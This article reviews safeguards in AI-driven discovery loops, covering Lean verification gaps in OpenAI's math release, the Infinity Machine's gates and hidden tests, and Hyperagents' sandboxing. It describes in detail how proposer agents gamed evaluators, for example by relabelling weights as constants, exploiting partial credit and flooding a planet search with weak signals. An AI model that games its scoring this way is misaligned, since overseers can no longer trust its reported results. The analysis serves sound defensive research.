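To prepare the release, OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians, set up procedures for revising papers, and included computer-checkable versions of many proofs, according to its statement *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The statement doesn't mention a person reviewing each manuscript before publication. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports, citing a company representative, that about half of the results were released without full verification.

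Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites Scientific American's report that experts had spotted it. Either way, the manuscripts were already public when the error was found. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation.

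Reviewing all 722 manuscripts would have taken one expert about three working years at one manuscript per day, which is an optimistic pace for research mathematics. The list of abstracts alone runs to about 40 pages. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one of those seven had a computer-checked proof.

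Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, suggested in the same report that OpenAI should have announced the computer-checked manuscripts first. That would have held back all three withdrawn papers, because none of them came with proof code. It would also have delayed more than half of the release, including many results that are probably correct, but this seems a minor drawback because the company could publish the rest a few months later.

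### What a proof checker settles

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A Lean file contains a formal statement of the theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic, the basic axioms and earlier results. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is true, no matter who or what wrote the proof.

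A proof checker can do most of the checking that people can't. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with about 17 million lines of Lean code, which would take a person about 47,000 hours to read at ten seconds per line. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit organization behind Lean ran the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof. Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, could have a bug, as earlier versions have had. But programmers have written it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

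People still have to check that the formal statement says what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, and a short Lean version states that

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean's natural numbers include zero, so this version is false. If a, b and c are all zero and n is 3, both sides are zero. The original theorem applies only to positive numbers.

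Lean accepts the false statement as valid code, but the kernel will not accept a proof of it, so somebody would probably notice the mistake. A true statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the code covered only n = 4, a case that Fermat proved, the kernel would accept a correct proof and the hard theorem would remain unproved. A loop that searches for proofs could exploit this loophole even if its evaluator worked perfectly.

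The release contains examples of such a gap, though not of cheating. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

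The paper and the code can also contain different proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and colleagues found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution to the problem, but someone who reads the paper to understand the checked proof is studying a different argument.

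OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists went through a planned approval step before release. A committee of five physicists held back the 1,147-page proof because they wanted to be convinced that it was correct. In November they accepted it and released the Lean code with an assessment. The remaining dispute is about the statement that was proved, so running the checker again can't resolve it. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the result is a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties.

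Checking a statement can take a lot of work. Xena gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Reading them at one minute per line would take about 93 hours. This is still far less time than reading the full proof would take, and people need to do it only once if they fix the statement before the search starts. The loop should then let the proposer write the proof but not change the statement or its definitions. The harness also has to reject proofs that add axioms, since the proposer could otherwise assume the result it was meant to prove.

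### Has a planned approval step stopped an exploit?

In the documented cases of discovery loops, no planned human approval step stopped an exploit before it worked. Outsiders found the faulty GPU kernels, researchers noticed the KV-cache exploits and the missing hallucination markers in their own results, and a person happened to step in when the AI Scientist's processes multiplied.

The closest example of human approval helping is the manual review in KernelBench-Verified, a benchmark study rather than a discovery loop. The reviewers examined only a handful of flagged kernels, each with a specific objection, which is much easier than looking for a rare exploit among 1,500 candidates.

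The lack of published cases in which a reviewer caught an exploit doesn't show that approval fails. Few published loops seem to have let a reviewer block a candidate, and a reviewer who rejects a suspicious program before release has little reason to write a paper about it. Google's engineers may have rejected several of AlphaEvolve's proposals because they looked suspicious. Unless companies publish what their reviewers reject, outsiders can't tell whether those reviewers catch exploits or approve everything.

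## How do the controls work together in one system?

The Infinity Machine combines containers, spending limits, hidden tests, an archive and approval gates, and its paper describes in detail where they failed. The study was small. Ganesan, an independent researcher working alone, spent six days and about $180 on the fourteen problems. All the proposers used the same model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and no experiment compared the system with and without a given control. The results can therefore show how these controls fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

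### A fixed core and an editable part

The system has a fixed core and an editable part. The core, which Ganesan calls the kernel, holds everything that would make the scores meaningless if an agent could change it: the evaluators, the private test data, the archive, the budget and the rules for accepting changes. The editable part holds the agents' prompts, tools and skills, a playbook of lessons from earlier runs, and the instructions for the meta agent. The meta agent proposes changes to everything in the editable part, including its own instructions.

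The agents cannot change the core, but Ganesan changed it many times during the six days to repair evaluators and to rewrite the list of search strategies that the harness assigns to proposers. The first session with the new list for mathematics produced one of the system's four advances in quantum information, so at least one important improvement came from a person editing the core.

Each solution gets a public score, which guides the search, and a private score, which no agent sees. Ganesan took this idea from the loop in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, where the private scores guide the search for better agents. The Infinity Machine's private scores have no influence on the search, so they don't become less reliable with use in the same way. When a problem has an exact check and no hidden data, however, both scores come from the same program, and any loophole in it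 affects both.

### One change at the gate

A change to the editable part has to pass a gate in the core:

1. The meta agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, reads the records of recent runs and proposes one edit. It has to state its evidence, the cause of the problem and what it expects the edit to fix.
2. The core checks which files the edit touches. It allows at most 12, all in the editable part, and every file in the core must stay identical to the last byte.
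3. The core tests the system with the edit on two sets of small programming tasks. The seen set has three tasks, such as reading a CSV file, and the unseen set has two, such as packing items into bins.
4. It rejects the edit if the score on either set falls by more than 0.03, or if the tests cost more than 1.5 times as much as with the current version.
5. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the core holds the edit for a person to review, because such a large gain may be false.

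Only one change has gone through the tests. It came from a separate step that turns run records into lessons for the playbook. This step produced four pieces of advice based on 16 runs, including one to try a restricted search for about 60 seconds before devoting more resources to it.

| Check | Current version | With the four lessons | Limit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seen tasks | 0.927 | 0.944 | At least 0.897 | Pass |
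| Unseen tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | At least 0.970 | Pass |
| Cost of the tests | $2.72 | $5.50 | At most $4.08 | Fail |

The gate rejected the lessons because they made the agent run more experiments, which doubled the cost. The small gain could be noise, since each task ran only once. All of the paper's discoveries therefore came from the original prompts and tools, and the system has not yet shown that it can improve itself.

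The cost limit worked as intended, but on a harmless change. Nobody has recorded an attempt to edit the core, so the file check remains untested. The hold for large gains could not have been triggered. The current version averaged 0.927 on three tasks, so if scores stop at 1, it must have scored at least 0.78 on each. No task could then gain more than 0.22, and the unseen tasks were already at the maximum. The hold would be useful only with harder tasks.

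Another weakness is that the gate compares each change only with the version before it. Five accepted changes that each raised the cost by half would make the system 7.6 times as expensive. Also comparing each change with the original version would prevent this.

The gate also isn't designed to detect cheating. The four lessons came from 16 runs, including a session in which proposers had gamed an evaluator. None of the lessons recommended the trick, but one that did would probably have passed, because advice on cheating at one problem needn't make an agent worse at reading CSV files.

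### Four gamed evaluators

In that session, the first of four incidents, proposers turned parameters into constants, which the evaluator didn't count, to shrink a neural network that adds ten-digit numbers. A comment in the code described one of the constants as "not a weight". An earlier session had found a genuine design with five parameters. The gamed version had one parameter and took two and a half minutes. The loophole lasted for one session of four runs. Ganesan then made the evaluator count any constant that acts as a weight, which brought the total back to five.

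The harness rewards a search strategy when a candidate beats its parent, so the exploit also affected the choice of strategies. The paper's figures show two such rewards in the first 16 runs. Two gamed runs among those 16 beat their parents, so they apparently earned both rewards. These early data seem to show only that proposers using one strategy had cheated, though Ganesan calls them "unambiguous" evidence for that strategy.

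The second incident involved partial credit. Proposers were looking for a quantum error-correcting code on seven qubits with a dimension K of at least 25, when the best known code had 24. A residual r measures how far a candidate is from being a valid code, and for a valid one it is practically zero. To guide the search, the evaluator gave an invalid candidate the value

(K − 1) + 0.999 × (−log₁₀ r) / 9,

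with the fraction limited to the range from 0 to 1. One proposer submitted a candidate with K = 25 and r = 0.072. Its value was 24 + 0.13 = 24.13, which beat the valid code's 24 although the candidate was not a code at all.

The paper doesn't report how the loophole was noticed. The next session on the problem began ten minutes after the gamed one, so the loophole probably lasted for a single session of four runs. The repaired formula gives partial credit only if r is below 0.01. If the rest of the formula is unchanged, an invalid candidate with K = 25 and r = 0.005 would still beat the valid code. Ranking every valid code above every invalid candidate would be safer.

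The other two incidents happened in a search for planets and other objects in data from TESS, a NASA satellite that measures the brightness of stars. Proposers submit a list of claims, and the evaluator measures each one again in the raw data. A planet that passes in front of its star causes a dip in brightness, called a transit. The first version of the evaluator accepted dips of 500 to 1,200%, although nothing can block more than 100% of a star's light. It also gave credit for sudden jumps in brightness and for about 90 easy-to-find pairs of stars that eclipse each other.

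Ganesan added physical limits, a test for jumps and a test for disturbances that also affect neighbouring stars. The loophole lasted for one round of three runs, and the paper doesn't explain how it was found. Under the new rules, the public score for the same list of claims fell from 94.5 to 30.5. The private score fell from 77.5 to 21.75, so the hidden test, which used later observations, had been giving false credit too.

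The new version limited the credit for common objects, but not for single dips (1 point each) or pairs of dips (3 points each). One proposer described this gap in its notebook, then submitted 279 weak signals (240 single dips and 39 pairs) worth up to 357 points. The pairs were weak evidence of planets because any two dips fit an orbit whose period equals the time between them. Ganesan cancelled the session after that round, then required at least three dips for a transit and capped the credit for singles and pairs.

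Ganesan left out one observing period at a time and found another flaw in a later version of the evaluator, which could accept a signal that appeared in only one period. Two of four new planet claims failed once the evaluator required consistency across periods. The final version accepted 77 of 109 known planets and candidates, and none of 80 random fake claims. That result is encouraging, but the true acceptance rate for random fakes could still be almost 4%, and a proposer would choose its claims more carefully than at random.

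### What the other controls contributed

All four exploits were loopholes, as expected when the evaluator runs outside the proposer's container. The containers and the locked evaluator may have prevented other kinds of cheating, but they had no effect on these four.

Ganesan credits two defences: private scores, and calibration of the evaluators with known good and bad examples. The four incidents are better evidence for calibration than for private scores, because hidden data don't correct a rule that rewards the wrong thing. In the seven-qubit task, the private score came from the same flawed formula as the public one. In the addition task, the hidden data contained different numbers to add, which doesn't change a network's parameter count. In the planet search, the private score was badly inflated.

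The proposers' notes disclosed two exploits and, in other tasks, reported Ganesan's own mistakes, such as a test program that crashed because some placeholders were still empty. A builder can't rely on proposers to report such problems, but asking every proposer to note risks for reviewers takes almost no effort.

The small size of the sessions also helped, because a gamed session had only three or four runs before someone repaired the evaluator. A loop that makes thousands of low-compute proposals could build on a false score hundreds of times in the same period.

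### Replacing the person who approves an evaluator

Normally, a person has to approve any evaluator that an agent writes before the Infinity Machine will use it. In autonomous mode, the system starts from a goal in plain text and continues to a finished report without human approval. An agent called the scout chooses an open problem, looks up the current record, and writes the evaluator and a starting solution. Three checks replace the person:

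- Calibration. The scout supplies at least four examples with known outcomes. The core runs the evaluator on them and checks that valid solutions get the right values. Invalid ones must fail or score no better than the starting solution.
- An adversarial audit. A second agent checks that the problem is still open and the record is current. It also writes invalid solutions that might fool the evaluator, and the core tests them all. If one gets through, the scout has to repair the task.
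- A blind re-check. After the search, a third agent gets the problem statement and the best solution, but not the evaluator. It writes its own program to check the solution, and the core compares the two results.

Ganesan ran this mode three times, for $27.42 in total. Each run tied the existing record.

| Problem | Record | Outcome of the audit | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A code that can correct two deleted bits | 223 words | Failed at first because the scout's record, 215, was out of date | $9.86 |
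| A sorting network for 31 inputs | 180 comparators | Passed, but the score was reversed | $7.59 |
| A code that mixes binary and ternary digits | 186 words | Passed | $9.97 |

In the first run, the auditor corrected an outdated record. The scout had taken its record of 215 words from a 2026 paper, but a public leaderboard already listed a code with 223. The auditor downloaded that code and confirmed that it was valid. Without the audit, the search could have found a code with 216 words and reported it as a discovery, even though a larger code was already known.

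The auditors wrote 85 invalid solutions over four audits, and the evaluators rejected every one. The solutions included extra-long words, digits from other alphabets and a list of every possible word. The attacks were scripted, so the result covers only tricks the auditors thought of. The blind re-check agreed with the evaluator in all three runs, so it had no error to catch.

### A reversed score

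A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which compares two numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The aim in the second run was to sort 31 numbers with fewer than 180 comparators. The scout wanted a network with 186 to score 0 and one with 175 to score 1, so it gave the range as "186 to 175". But for problems where smaller is better, the core gives a score of 1 to the first number in the range. The installed score for a network with v comparators was therefore

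(v − 175) / 11, when it should have been (186 − v) / 11.

| Network | Comparators | Intended score | Installed score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard construction | 186 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Record plus one useless comparator | 181 | 0.455 | 0.545 |
| Record | 180 | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| A new record, if found | 179 | 0.636 | 0.364 |

A proposer could have raised its score by adding a comparator that did nothing. The error did no damage, because no proposer submitted a larger network and the search didn't find one with 179 comparators. If the search had found one, the harness would have recorded a failure. The new record would have been only about 57% as likely as a copy of the old one to become a parent, and it would have gone unreported because the final steps use the highest-scoring candidate.

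All three checks missed the error, for different reasons.

Calibration missed it because the core checked that the number of comparators matched the expected number, but didn't compare the resulting scores with each other. The information for that comparison was available, since the first three networks in the table were all calibration cases. The core also checked that the range extended beyond the record, but 175 to 186 does so in either direction.

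The audit missed the problem because the auditor read the range the same way the scout did. It reported that the record would score 0.545 but didn't compare this with the core's score of 0.455. Its attacks couldn't reveal the problem either, because the auditor was looking for invalid networks that the evaluator would accept, and a network with a useless comparator can still be valid.

The blind re-check missed the error because it never used the score. Its agent correctly confirmed that the network sorts every possible input and has 180 comparators. Hiding the evaluator keeps the agent from repeating the evaluator's mistakes, but here it also hid the part of the task that was wrong.

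The agent that wrote the final report noticed the discrepancy between 0.545 and 0.455 but used 0.455 without finding out why the figures differed. A rule that stops the run whenever two agents report different scores for the same solution would have caught the error before the search began if the core had applied it to the audit.

Ganesan proposes checking that better calibration cases get higher scores. The core could also prevent the mistake entirely by putting the two ends of the range in the right order itself, since it already has the information about whether a task rewards large or small values.

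On the same day, Ganesan made the same mistake in a chip-design task and cancelled the task before any proposer ran. The three automatic checks mostly tested whether the evaluator accepted the right objects, while a person who looks at the first scores can ask whether they make sense. This one example doesn't prove that people are better at noticing such errors.

### Hyperagents: more freedom inside a fixed boundary

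*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta and several universities that gives its agents more freedom. It extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, where a fixed procedure decides what an agent should improve next. A hyperagent is a single program that contains both the agent that does the task and the agent that makes improvements, and it can rewrite both.

| | Infinity Machine | Hyperagents |
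| --- | --- | --- |
| Can agents change how they make improvements? | Yes, if the change passes the gate | Yes |
| When does the system keep a change? | When scores hold up and costs stay within the limit | When the new agent compiles |
| Who writes the evaluator? | A person, or an agent in autonomous mode | People |
| Can agents change how the system selects parents? | No | Only in one experiment |
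| Accepted changes so far | None | Many |

A hyperagent can't edit the evaluator, the task data, the language model or the number of turns. Zhang and colleagues say this is partly to prevent evaluation gaming. The system doesn't block changes that lower the score, because a weak agent may lead to a better one later. An agent with a bad change can therefore stay in the archive, but it can't alter its own score by editing the evaluator.

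The agents still had room to improve. They built tools for tracking their results and a memory that lasted between turns. Agents that had evolved on two other tasks then raised the test score of a math-grading agent from 0 to 0.630 in 50 turns, while the starting agent typically produced no gain. Part of the gain came from learning the required answer format, since the first math-grading agent scored 0 only because its format was wrong.

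Separate tests help show whether such gains are real. On a coding benchmark, the score rose by 0.200 on the tasks that guided the search and by 0.183 on the full benchmark, most of which the agents had not seen. The gap of 0.017 gives little sign of reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues warn about evaluation gaming but report no case of it, so there is no record of the fixed evaluator stopping an attack.

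### How closed was the network?

The paper lists "restricted internet access" among its safeguards but doesn't explain how the researchers enforced it. According to the shell tool's description, the agent can't reach the internet through the tool but can install packages from a mirror. That description is text given to the model, so it doesn't show that anything would block a connection.

Documentation for the released code, hosted on Mintlify, gives a different impression. It says the containers use the host's network so that agents can reach the model providers. A container with this setting can connect to anything the host can, unless the host blocks the connection. The safety page also warns that code in the container could make network requests and calls the sandbox an incomplete security boundary.

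The two accounts are compatible if Meta's own machines restricted the traffic. But anyone who runs the released code with the documented settings should assume the network is open until a test shows otherwise. The Infinity Machine, whose proposers work offline, avoids this problem.

### When agents choose the parents

In the main Hyperagents experiments, parent selection, which is part of the outer loop, was fixed. An appendix to the paper describes one experiment that let the agents rewrite it, but the evaluator stayed fixed in that experiment too. This explains why accounts also differ on whether the agents could change the outer loop. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports that they couldn't, but also mentions early experiments in which they changed parent selection.

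Zhang and colleagues compared three ways to choose parents, running each five times. The figures are average scores on test tasks in paper reviewing and robotics, where the starting agent scored 0.030.

| Parent selection | Test score |
| --- | --- |
| Random throughout | 0.428 |
| Random at first, then rewritten by the agents | 0.491 |
| Fixed rule designed by people | 0.532 |

The differences are not statistically significant. In every run, the agents invented rules that balance high-scoring candidates against rarely used ones, but these rules didn't surpass the human design. On this evidence, a builder can keep parent selection fixed with little loss in performance.

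Letting agents choose the parents also creates a new risk. In this experiment, the newest agent in the archive chooses, whatever its score. It can't use the selection code to raise that score, but it could spread without doing so by favouring its own descendants. The paper reports no such case. According to Mintlify's *generate loop*, the released code leaves this option off by default and, when a user turns it on, runs the selection code in a container instead of on the host. This is a sensible precaution because agents can rewrite the selection code, which makes it no more trustworthy than any other candidate.

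### Should the evaluator change too?

A fixed evaluator can stop rewarding improvement once an agent reaches the maximum score. In Ganesan's chip-design task, the score reached its maximum once a design used half as much energy as the original. Both proposers in the first round passed that point, and a later proposer returned its parent design unchanged because nothing more could raise the score. After Ganesan raised the target, the search cut energy use by more than half again.

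*The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a system in which the evaluator evolves with the agent, so the test gets harder as the agent improves. Alex Iacob, who led the work, argues that a self-improving agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it". An evolving evaluator would address the problem in the chip task without waiting for a person to notice it. But each new version could also introduce a loophole or a reversed score, so the harness would have to repeat the calibration tests and rescore the archived candidates after every change.
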